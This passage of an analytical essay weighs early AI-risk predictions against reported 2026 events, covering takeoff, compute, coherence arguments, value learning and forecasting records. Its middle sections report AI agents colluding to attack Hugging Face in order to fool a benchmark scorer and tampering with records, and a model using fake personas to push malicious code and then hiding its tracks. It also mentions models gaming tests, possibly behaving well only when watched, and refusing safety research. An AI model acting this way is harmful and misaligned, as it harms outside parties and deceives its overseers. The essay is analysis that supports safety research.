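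A modest lead could also become more important if everyone speeds up. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If both companies start moving ten times as fast and the gap is still three months, the leader is ahead by progress that used to take two and a half years. Yudkowsky could then turn out to be right about the leader's advantage, although he was wrong about the reason.

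The claim that growth stays inside one project was wrong about how AI reached its present level. It could still be right about later progress if the gap between the leading company and its rivals widens as AI takes over more of the research. To find out, independent evaluators would need to test the best internal models of several companies at the same time and repeat the comparison every few months, because comparing public models will not settle the question.

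### Algorithms and hardware

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. People who expected human-level AI to fit on an old desktop would not have predicted spending on this scale.

Training a leading model can take something like 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A desktop from 1996, generously assumed to perform a billion operations a second, would need 10¹⁷ seconds, or about three billion years. The comparison is flawed in one respect, because Yudkowsky was talking about running a finished mind, which takes far less computation than training one. No human designer has come close to writing a human-level mind for such a machine. A perfect designer might be able to, and no experiment has ruled that out, but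 an argument about how AI will arrive has to be based on what real designers can do.

1a3orn's verdict on algorithms needs more revision. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI's capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and helped discover the scaling laws that persuaded companies to train ever larger models, so he is unlikely to underrate hardware. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there pointed out that the claim covers only most of the models, so the very largest may have used more.

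Outside estimates also show large gains. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, reaching the same result would take 1/216 as much computing power after three years. Yudkowsky expected returns on algorithms to dominate during an intelligence explosion, and he now has better evidence for this than he had in 2023.

That does not show that little hardware is needed. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use computing power. A company might spend a moderate amount on training the final model and a great deal on finding out how to train it.

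Many algorithms are also useful only at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone working on a desktop would test it, see almost no benefit and discard it. The transformer is a real example, with an advantage that Epoch AI puts at 10- to 50-fold at large scale.

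DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, shows how far a company can reduce the computing power used in training. Export controls kept its makers from buying the best chips, and they trained it in about 2.8 million chip-hours. That was impressively low for a leading model, but it would still have taken a single chip more than 300 years.

The early model was therefore partly right about the importance of algorithms but wrong about the need for hardware. The mistake had practical consequences, because Yudkowsky had warned in 2006 that there would be no visible installation to watch, whereas advanced AI is actually developed in data centres that governments can find and count. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, though, models that are dangerous today will need much less hardware later, and his warning could become more accurate.

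The best test would be to hold computing power fixed. If a company stopped adding chips and its AI researchers kept improving models at the same pace, that would mean hardware matters much less than it now seems to. No company is likely to try this voluntarily. An easier substitute is to record how many years pass between when an ability first appears in a leading model and when it appears in a model trained on a small budget without copying a larger model's outputs.

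### Weeks, months or years

Nothing so far resembles a jump from human to far superhuman ability in weeks. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take them twelve hours, by METR's standard of succeeding half the time. The length of task that models can handle now doubles about every four months, down from seven. That is extremely fast for a technology, but gradual enough to follow from year to year.

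It has also been uneven. Claude is far better than people at speeding up training code but worse at choosing which problems are worth working on. AI did not reach human level on any single day, so there is no obvious date from which to time a takeoff. Garfinkel objected in 2020 that the classic arguments skipped over this uneven period.

Yudkowsky could reply that the jump he predicted has not started. In his comparison with Fermi's reactor, AI has not reached the critical layer while people still have to choose the research directions, so he would expect steady progress up to now. The reply is sound, but someone who expected slow progress throughout would have predicted the same thing for these years. The progress so far therefore does little to support his theory.

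Cotra thinks the end of the steady period may be near. She first works out how much AI must already be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled. She treats an AI's ability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. For the total to double from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithmic progress must triple from one unit to three.

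Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same computing power, tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts the necessary increase at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times. If improved models raise that number further, she says, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

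The calculation is useful mainly for showing how strongly the answer depends on the assumptions. If computing power matters more than labour, the implied help from AI is larger, but further help will achieve less. The calculation's agreement with the staff's own estimate adds little support, given METR's criticism of such surveys.

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, was more cautious about the same evidence. In Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, he separates the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research from the prospect that progress will then keep accelerating. METR's findings made him much more confident that automation would come soon. To judge what follows, he breaks the loop into links:

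- *Better AI supplies more research labour.* A moderate improvement in the models produced a great deal of extra labour, so this link is much stronger than he had thought.
- *More labour produces more research.* A doubling of progress without a matching jump in computing power rules out the view that hardware strictly limits research. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow things down later.
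- *More research produces better AI.* This looks a little stronger than before, since recent progress also came from methods, such as reinforcement learning, that happened to work well.

He concludes that an explosion "still could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

Whether the self-improvement loop leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how long each doubling of ability takes compared with the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next doubling takes 26 weeks and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit within 26/(1 − 0.8), or 130 weeks, unless a physical limit stopped them first. If each doubling instead took 110 percent as long as the one before, AI would keep improving, but its growth rate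 would keep falling.

Even in the explosive case, about 125 weeks and fifteen doublings pass before a doubling takes less than a week. A process can therefore be explosive in the mathematical sense and still give people more than two years of visible acceleration. Yudkowsky's picture would fit only the very end of the process. A faster start or a steeper decline in doubling time would give less warning.

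Other forecasts also use timescales of months or years. Mowshowitz reports an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027 and AI comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people still direct it, or AI builds its own successors. Anthropic thinks the second is most likely. It has already found that human reviewers cannot keep up when AI writes more code, and it expects each solved bottleneck to expose another. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

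The prediction of a takeoff within weeks was therefore wrong about progress so far, but it could still prove right about what follows full automation. As of 2026, a takeoff over one or several years looks much better supported than one within weeks, because building hardware and running experiments take time. Even that would leave little time to pass a law or test a new way of controlling AI.

Evidence on whether an intelligence explosion will happen could arrive soon. If a company hands nearly all its research to AI and progress settles at two or three times the old pace, the explosion will have failed to happen where it should have been easiest to see. If the pace doubles, then doubles again in less time, while computing power grows no faster than before, an explosion will be under way. Davidson asks companies to publish how much their algorithms improve training at different scales, which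 would help distinguish these cases in advance. Kaplan and his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, have published curves showing how well their models predict text after pretraining. These are a start, but they leave out reinforcement learning, so they could miss much of any acceleration that came from it.

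## The goals of AI systems: predictions against events

The early AI risk thinkers also predicted that an advanced AI would act as an expected-utility maximizer with a goal its makers had specified badly, and that it would seek power and resources whatever that goal was. For years there was little to compare these predictions with, because AI systems did not pursue anything for long. By the summer of 2026, developers were running agents that worked for days with little supervision, and some attacked companies and people unconnected to their tasks.

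### What the coherence argument can predict

The expectation that AI would become a utility maximizer relied on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It is about an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The agent's preferences have to meet four conditions:

- Of any two lotteries, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
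- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- If it prefers A to B, it also prefers any gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it had given every outcome a number and always picked the lottery with the highest expected number. Its own choices determine the numbers. The best outcome can be set at 1 and the worst at 0. If the agent is then indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best and a 30 percent chance of the worst, the middling outcome is worth 0.7.

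Coherence arguments add a reason to expect capable agents to meet these conditions, which is that breaking them leaves an agent worse off. Suppose an agent prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap for a fruit it prefers. It swaps its apple for a pear, the pear for an orange and the orange for an apple, which leaves it with an apple again and three cents poorer.

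In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes how people applied coherence arguments to AI. The argument is that an agent that departs from expected-utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. People are unlikely to catch a superintelligent AI making such a mistake, because it would notice first. It should therefore look to us like a utility maximizer, which would seek resources and resist being switched off.

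Shah objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximizes a function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which the robot twitches at every moment and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. The theorem alone therefore gives no more reason to expect an AI to seize resources than to expect it to twitch.

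*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that he overlooks a connection between coherence and pursuing goals. One way to restore the connection is to limit what the utility function can depend on. If an agent values only how much fruit and money it ends up with, paying three cents to get the same apple back is a mistake, and the theorem rules it out. But that limit is an assumption about what the agent values, and it does not follow from the theorem.

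Probably the best reply is Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), which treats coherence as a pressure on an agent over time. An agent that already wants things in the world, and can change itself, has a reason to remove inconsistencies that keep it from getting what it wants. That seems right, but how strong the pressure is remains an empirical question. Grace later gave an example in which the pressure achieves nothing. An agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences are still circular.

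Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls a machine that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximizer a "pseudo-agent". Every real machine is at best a pseudo-agent, because calculating the best action in every situation would take an impossible amount of computing. A thermostat is near one end of the range, and a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire is near the other. Grace doubts that customers would want the second kind. She points out that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

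In one of the futures she sketched, most demand was for systems that turn an input into an output without pursuing any goal. Instead, developers trained models to act as agents and to persist until a task was done, because that made them more useful. The early thinkers were right to expect AI to become more goal-directed, but commercial demand and training explain this better than the coherence argument does. Nobody has shown that today's agents became persistent by making their own preferences more consistent.

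### Understanding human values and acting on them

In 2007, Yudkowsky illustrated how hard it is to specify a goal by describing an imaginary device that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far away from it, so the building explodes and throws her out. The person could add that she must be alive, then that she must be unhurt, but the list of things that matter has no obvious end.

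Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had weakened the case that human values are hard to specify. He reasoned that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can, so developers could use a model's judgements as a measure of what people value, without listing those values themselves. He claimed that the early thinkers had expected a usable description of human values to be much harder to obtain, not that they had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand those values.

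Yudkowsky and his colleagues answered that they had always expected a superintelligence to be good at predicting what people would say. They said the difficulty was making it prefer what people prefer. Even if a wish-granting device could hold a conversation, someone would still have to give it the right goals.

Bostrom's text supports them on this point. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines a reader protesting that an AI with the goal of making people happy must know that its programmers did not mean for it to drug them. He replies, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its goal is to make people happy, so the programmers' intentions are useful to it only as a means to that goal. For instance, it might study those intentions so that it could pretend to share them until it was strong enough to stop.

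Another chapter of the book supports Barnett. Bostrom says there that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it all the way down to mathematical operations and memory addresses. He also considers machines that learn values, but warns against waiting until a machine is clever enough to grasp people's intentions easily, since by then it would resist changes to its goals. Models instead came to grasp intentions early, while they were still far too weak to resist retraining. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues has conceded that neither of them expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science.

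Grace makes a related criticism of Yudkowsky's claim that human value is "fragile". He argued that if someone left boredom out of a machine's values, the machine might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. Networks that learn from photographs almost never make that mistake. They get many things slightly wrong, and an AI with slightly wrong values might be no worse than a person with different values. She allows for one serious exception, in which training produces a network that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goals its developers want, while its real goals could be almost anything.

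Barnett was therefore right that one part of the problem, which the early thinkers had written about at length, turned out easier than they expected. It is still uncertain whether a model that knows what people want will act on that knowledge, and in July 2026 two groups of agents often did not.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must retrieve a piece of data from a program by exploiting one particular flaw. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the results.

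Within hours, some of the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the benchmark. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that a scorer would read their records and fail them for getting the answer in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

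Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To see what might turn up | 44 |
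| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To get the target program reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The counts are rough. The researchers did not have time to check them in detail, and the model that did the sorting, GPT-5.6 Sol, had supplied about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The researchers noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. They could cover only the dates OpenAI set and seven questions the two sides had agreed on, and OpenAI could remove confidential material. They say that removals other than those the report notes did not affect their conclusions.

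Much of this fits instrumental convergence. No one had asked the agents to collect credentials or gain control of other people's computers. They pursued these things because they were useful for something else. Agents with different tasks worked together on methods that would help all of them. The table makes it easy to believe the verdict Muehlhauser obtained from Claude, that some of Omohundro's drives have appeared.

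The early text closest to the July events is Bostrom's story of a paperclip-making AI that has finished its work but keeps counting in case it has made a mistake. The agents in July also had what they needed, but went to extreme lengths to remove a remaining doubt about whether it would count. Their doubt was baseless, which makes them look less intelligent than Bostrom's AI but doesn't make the comparison more reassuring.

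The incident is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it seems, though. The thesis is about agents with very different final goals, but nearly all of these agents, perhaps all, had tasks from the same benchmark and faced the same scorer. The evidence would be much stronger if agents with unrelated jobs, such as booking travel and editing film, had each started collecting credentials.

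Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly imagined a single agent with a single goal, but this attack involved hundreds of agents, about 95 percent of them running one unreleased OpenAI model. They had to organize themselves. Some handed out assignments, while others duplicated work, overwrote each other's files or complained that other agents were reckless. The agent that had found working credentials for Hugging Face later vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to data, because it considered this social engineering. The agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. A network that had learned many separate rules of conduct in training, and applied them unevenly, might well break into a company's servers and then refuse to send such an email, but a maximizer with one scale of values would be unlikely to do so.

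The agents' willingness to give up their own chances is harder to interpret. Several ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own task, and some ended their own runs early as a result. Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents to preserve themselves, but only because survival is usually useful for reaching a goal, and many of these agents thought they had already lost. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That belief explains why an agent would not mind stopping, but not why an agent with no goal beyond its own score would use its last efforts to help others.

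Training may explain the agents' cooperation. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, and others said that these models had been improvising message boards since at least May. The agents may also have been imitating how people behave in teams. Or, since most were copies of one model, each may have treated the others' success as its own, in which case the group behaved somewhat more like one agent after all. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings don't show which explanation is right.

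The agents' reasoning gives clearer evidence of whether they understood what people wanted. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it", while another refused to take part. In the roughly 1,300 records the investigators searched, only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did so.

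Some LessWrong readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed the benchmark. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents facing an impossible task are especially likely to look for a way to cheat. This explains well why the attack began during this test rather than another, but it hardly excuses the agents, because people will often give AI impossible tasks without realizing it.

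A member of the site's team wrote there that people had predicted such behaviour "long ago", but only in outline. The writer had expected clever, deceptive agents pursuing pointless goals, but had not foreseen agents recruiting others to sacrifice themselves, or the reasons they would give. The early thinkers deserve credit here for the outline but not the details. Omohundro's argument gave people a reason to expect agents to seek credentials, but no one could have derived the rest from it.

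Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, compares the attack with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or opened answer files. Measured from that cheating, she considers the attack more than halfway to AI taking over, beginning with the AI company itself. She admits that the agents were "really not trying very hard" to hide from people. They tampered with records to fool the scorer, though the same techniques could mislead a human reader. A commenter asked whether "rogue" was the right word for systems trying so hard to complete their task. This objection is less opposed to Cotra's view than it sounds, since the early argument was always about machines that try too hard to complete a task. But Cotra's estimate depends on future agents having goals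 that last longer than a test, and these agents gave little sign of that.

### The attack on a software project

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a different hacking exercise. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

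Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. UK AISI describes the deception as "a by-product of pursuing the task", which is close to how Omohundro defined his drives. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind.

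The agents also ignored some targets that a power-seeking machine should have pursued. None tried to break out of the secure environment or attack UK AISI's own systems, although the institute's computers would have been more valuable than a stranger's software project. Their aims were limited to the exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look unsolvable by legitimate means, but Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed.

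In October UK AISI published a study that tested whether the model could be excused because it thought it was playing a game. Hacking exercises often include invented people, and no one had forbidden it to deceive them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

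This is the clearest evidence so far for Yudkowsky's side of the dispute with Barnett. The model could correctly state who would be hurt, but that knowledge did not reliably guide its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but weaker results in other companies' models.

But the excuses do not fit the early picture of a maximizer, which would care only about its task and have no need to persuade itself that its victims were imaginary. More likely, training had given Mythos 5 a strong habit of finishing tasks and a weaker habit of avoiding harm, and the model had learned to reason its way around the conflict, much as people do. This danger would differ from the one Bostrom described, because a developer could in principle strengthen the weaker habit. It might also be harder to detect, since the model's written reasoning would sound innocent.

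### How often models do what people intend

Most of the agents in UK AISI's exercise behaved well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine bad runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or about 21 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35, and the other five models had none in 44 runs combined. If every capable agent shared this tendency, it should have appeared more evenly across the models, although some of those five may have been too weak to try.

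Anthropic has also searched its own records, after discovering that Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests. In those cases, the instructions wrongly said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

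Four in 481 million transcripts is less than one in a hundred million, but that rate doesn't measure how likely Claude is to misbehave when it can, because most of the transcripts gave it no opportunity and the search relied on Claude to judge Claude's behavior. The 21 percent figure overstates the risk in ordinary work, because it comes from a hard hacking task with the safeguards off. The figures suggest that serious misconduct is very rare in ordinary work and can become common under pressure. An expected-utility maximizer with a bad goal might produce this pattern by waiting for its chance, but so might a mostly well-trained system with a few bad habits. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely tried to hide from people, and Mythos 5 covered its tracks to finish its assigned exercise.

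UK AISI has looked for hidden aims more directly, by simulating a model's work inside an AI company and checking whether the model sabotages AI safety research. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage in an early round with four leading models. Two Claude models often refused to help with safety research, which is inconvenient, but they gave their reasons openly, whereas a scheming model would hide them.

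Newer Claude models also attacked less often than Mythos 5 when UK AISI replayed the July exercise. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize would expect this, since they think developers will keep finding and correcting such faults. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. If training explains it, developers have corrected a dangerous habit in a model capable of doing real damage. Otherwise, the models may have learned to behave well only when they think they are being tested, which is how Bostrom expected a treacherous turn to begin.

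## How far the record supports trusting today's models

Many current AI risk researchers inherited the early thinkers' priority and parts of their model of the risk. Anyone who relies on these researchers' advice has to decide how much the early record should count for or against them. Matthews decided to trust the whole community much more, while Garfinkel warned against special deference to its best-known member. Both can be partly right, because the same record can justify more trust in some respects and less in others.

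### Updating on a mixed record

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. If *H* is the claim and *E* is the evidence, the new confidence is

*P*(*H*|*E*) = *P*(*E*|*H*)*P*(*H*) / [*P*(*E*|*H*)*P*(*H*) + *P*(*E*|not *H*)*P*(not *H*)].

Evidence therefore supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone starts with 30 percent confidence that the group's model is sound, meaning mostly right about how people will build advanced AI and how it could go wrong. Suppose also that a group with a sound model would have a 90 percent chance of choosing the right priority, and a group with an unsound model would have a 40 percent chance of choosing it, by luck or from some simpler argument. Learning that the group chose the right priority raises the person's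 confidence to 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), or about 49 percent.

The person then learns that several of the predicted mechanisms failed. If this had a 20 percent chance of happening when the model is sound and a 70 percent chance when it isn't, confidence in the model drops to 0.2 × 0.49 / (0.2 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.51), or about 22 percent. That is lower than the 30 percent the person started with, even though the group got its main conclusion right.

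The 40 percent figure is easy to dispute because events have so far confirmed only that AI matters greatly, which Kurzweil also expected, and not that it threatens human survival. If a group with an unsound model had an 80 percent chance of correctly predicting AI's importance, that success would raise confidence only from 30 to 33 percent, and the failures would then lower it to 12 percent.

The number of failures also makes a large difference. Take the early account's four claims about growth, which concerned self-improvement, a single leading project, little hardware and a fast takeoff. Suppose each claim has a one in three chance of failing if the model is sound and a two in three chance if it isn't, independently of the others. Each failure then halves the odds that the model is sound, and each success doubles them. Starting from 49 percent, the results are:

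| Claims that failed, out of four | Confidence that the model is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 6% |

By late 2026, AI was speeding up AI research, but the claims about a single project and little hardware had held up poorly. Confidence in the model ends up at 19 percent if fast takeoff also counts as a failure, and at about 33 percent if it is left out as undecided. So even with these numbers, whether the record raises or lowers confidence depends on a prediction that nobody can score yet.

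The table also makes the failures look more numerous than they are, because the claims are not fully independent. If advanced AI needs enormous data centres, a small team with a few insights is unlikely to build it first. The failures about hardware and small teams are therefore partly the same mistake, and should count for less than two separate ones.

Whether the group is unusually good at finding important problems that others ignore is a separate question. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is. If such a group had a 50 percent chance of taking up AI risk so early, and an ordinary group had a 10 percent chance, the success raises the 30 percent to 68 percent. Yudkowsky's mistake about desktop computers hardly affects this figure, since people can notice a problem without knowing how much hardware is involved. His false alarm about nanotechnology does lower it.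 If an ordinary group was twice as likely as an unusually good one to issue such a warning, the figure drops to 52 percent, still well above the initial 30 percent.

A record of identifying neglected subjects is a reason to listen when the same people point to another one, but a much weaker reason to accept their account of what will happen.

### Warnings, mechanisms and probabilities

Someone can trust a group's warnings enough to look into the dangers it raises without accepting its explanation of how those dangers would come about, as Scott Aaronson's change of mind shows.

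Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on what should make people panic about AI. They thought it wildly implausible that a self-improving superintelligence would emerge from some hacker's basement without warning. If one were coming, people would first see AI agents break out of containment, conspire to hack websites, and solve major mathematical problems, and that would be the time to panic. Aaronson now thinks "the wild prophecies have come true", and he has no patience with people who dismiss each new achievement and say they will pay attention at the next one.

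His account supports the warnings much more than it supports the basement story. The sceptics he describes correctly expected visible signs to come first. They were wrong about how soon this would happen, and perhaps about how much to prepare, but they had good reason to doubt a sudden explosion with no warning.

Trusting a group's probabilities is harder to justify than trusting either its warnings or its mechanisms. People can check a forecaster who makes many predictions, because events given an 80 percent chance should happen about four times in five, but they can't check estimates of human extinction this way. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, said he would put the chance of doom at 90 percent if he had to pick a number, with all sorts of caveats. Garfinkel had put the risk in the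 low to middle single-digit percentages. Both know the early arguments well, so knowing those arguments is not enough to settle the number.

### Short-range forecasts

Forecasts about the next year or two are much easier to check. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared several groups' expectations with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, though not by much. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take between six and eighteen would have done well.

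Some of the forecasts he scored were his own:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
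| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| First AI solution of a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (survey of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecasts were the worst. The surveyed researchers, all of whom had published at leading conferences, answered in December 2024. The milestone was less than two years away, and their forecast missed it by about 28 years. Todd himself had given it only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

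Todd thinks he made two main mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the scale. When test scores grow by a steady ratio, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will guess far too low.

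Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly good. Forecasters expected 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best result was 40.7, but they were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Todd's larger errors therefore come partly from his choice of questions and their time horizons. He also scored himself, though not generously.

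This record does favour people close to the early thinkers. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered wildly aggressive, turned out to be among the most accurate forecasts, and Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its scenario. Its authors deserve more trust about the pace of AI over the next year. But the scenario also describes AI escaping human control, and revenue and benchmark scores don't test that part. Company leaders forecast the pace well too, so anyone who treated accurate forecasts of pace as evidence about the danger would also have to trust those leaders when they say the danger is manageable.

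### Whether today's model will also be replaced

People who worried about AI once expected a program that rewrites its own code, then analysed idealized utility maximizers, and now mostly study language models. Their arguments changed as well. A pessimist about the field can argue that if each earlier model seemed convincing and was then replaced, the present one will probably be replaced too. Philosophers of science call this kind of argument the pessimistic induction.

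The history of AI itself gives it some support. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander lists the main steps on the way to modern language models:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- networks with several layers in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer in 2017
- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
- models that reason at length before answering in 2024

Three of these steps came in the sixteen years after 2010. If such steps arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within five years is 1 − e^(−15/16), or about 61 percent.

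Alexander argues that needing a new paradigm would not make human-level AI distant, because the field has produced new ones quickly. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the limits of language models as a reason to relax. The list also shows that some steps are much larger than others. Models that reason at length still use transformers, and most methods for testing chatbots also work on these models. Another step of that size would leave much of today's safety research usable, but the change from hand-written programs to trained networks did not leave much of the earlier safety research usable.

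Researchers can also reply that they now have real systems to study. The early thinkers could argue for years about how a capable agent would behave because they had no way to check. In 2026, such claims could be proved wrong within months. Around February, the host of a podcast interview with Byrnes said he was coming to doubt that any task would drive an AI to optimize the whole universe. Coding agents did their work, stopped and waited for the next instruction, and he had not expected that to be so easy to achieve. By July, agents were attacking outside companies to get better marks. Neither observation settled how dangerous AI is, but each gave him and people like him something specific to explain.

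This reply is strong for claims about current models but weaker for claims about superintelligence, because researchers can only test existing systems, and the dangerous ones might work differently.

#### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025) thinks AI methods will change a great deal. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that most of the field mistakenly treats language models as a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence. He puts the share of people in AI safety, alignment and governance who do this at "probably >95%". He says that when asked directly, they agree that methods may change a great deal, but they answer every other question about the future as though methods won't.

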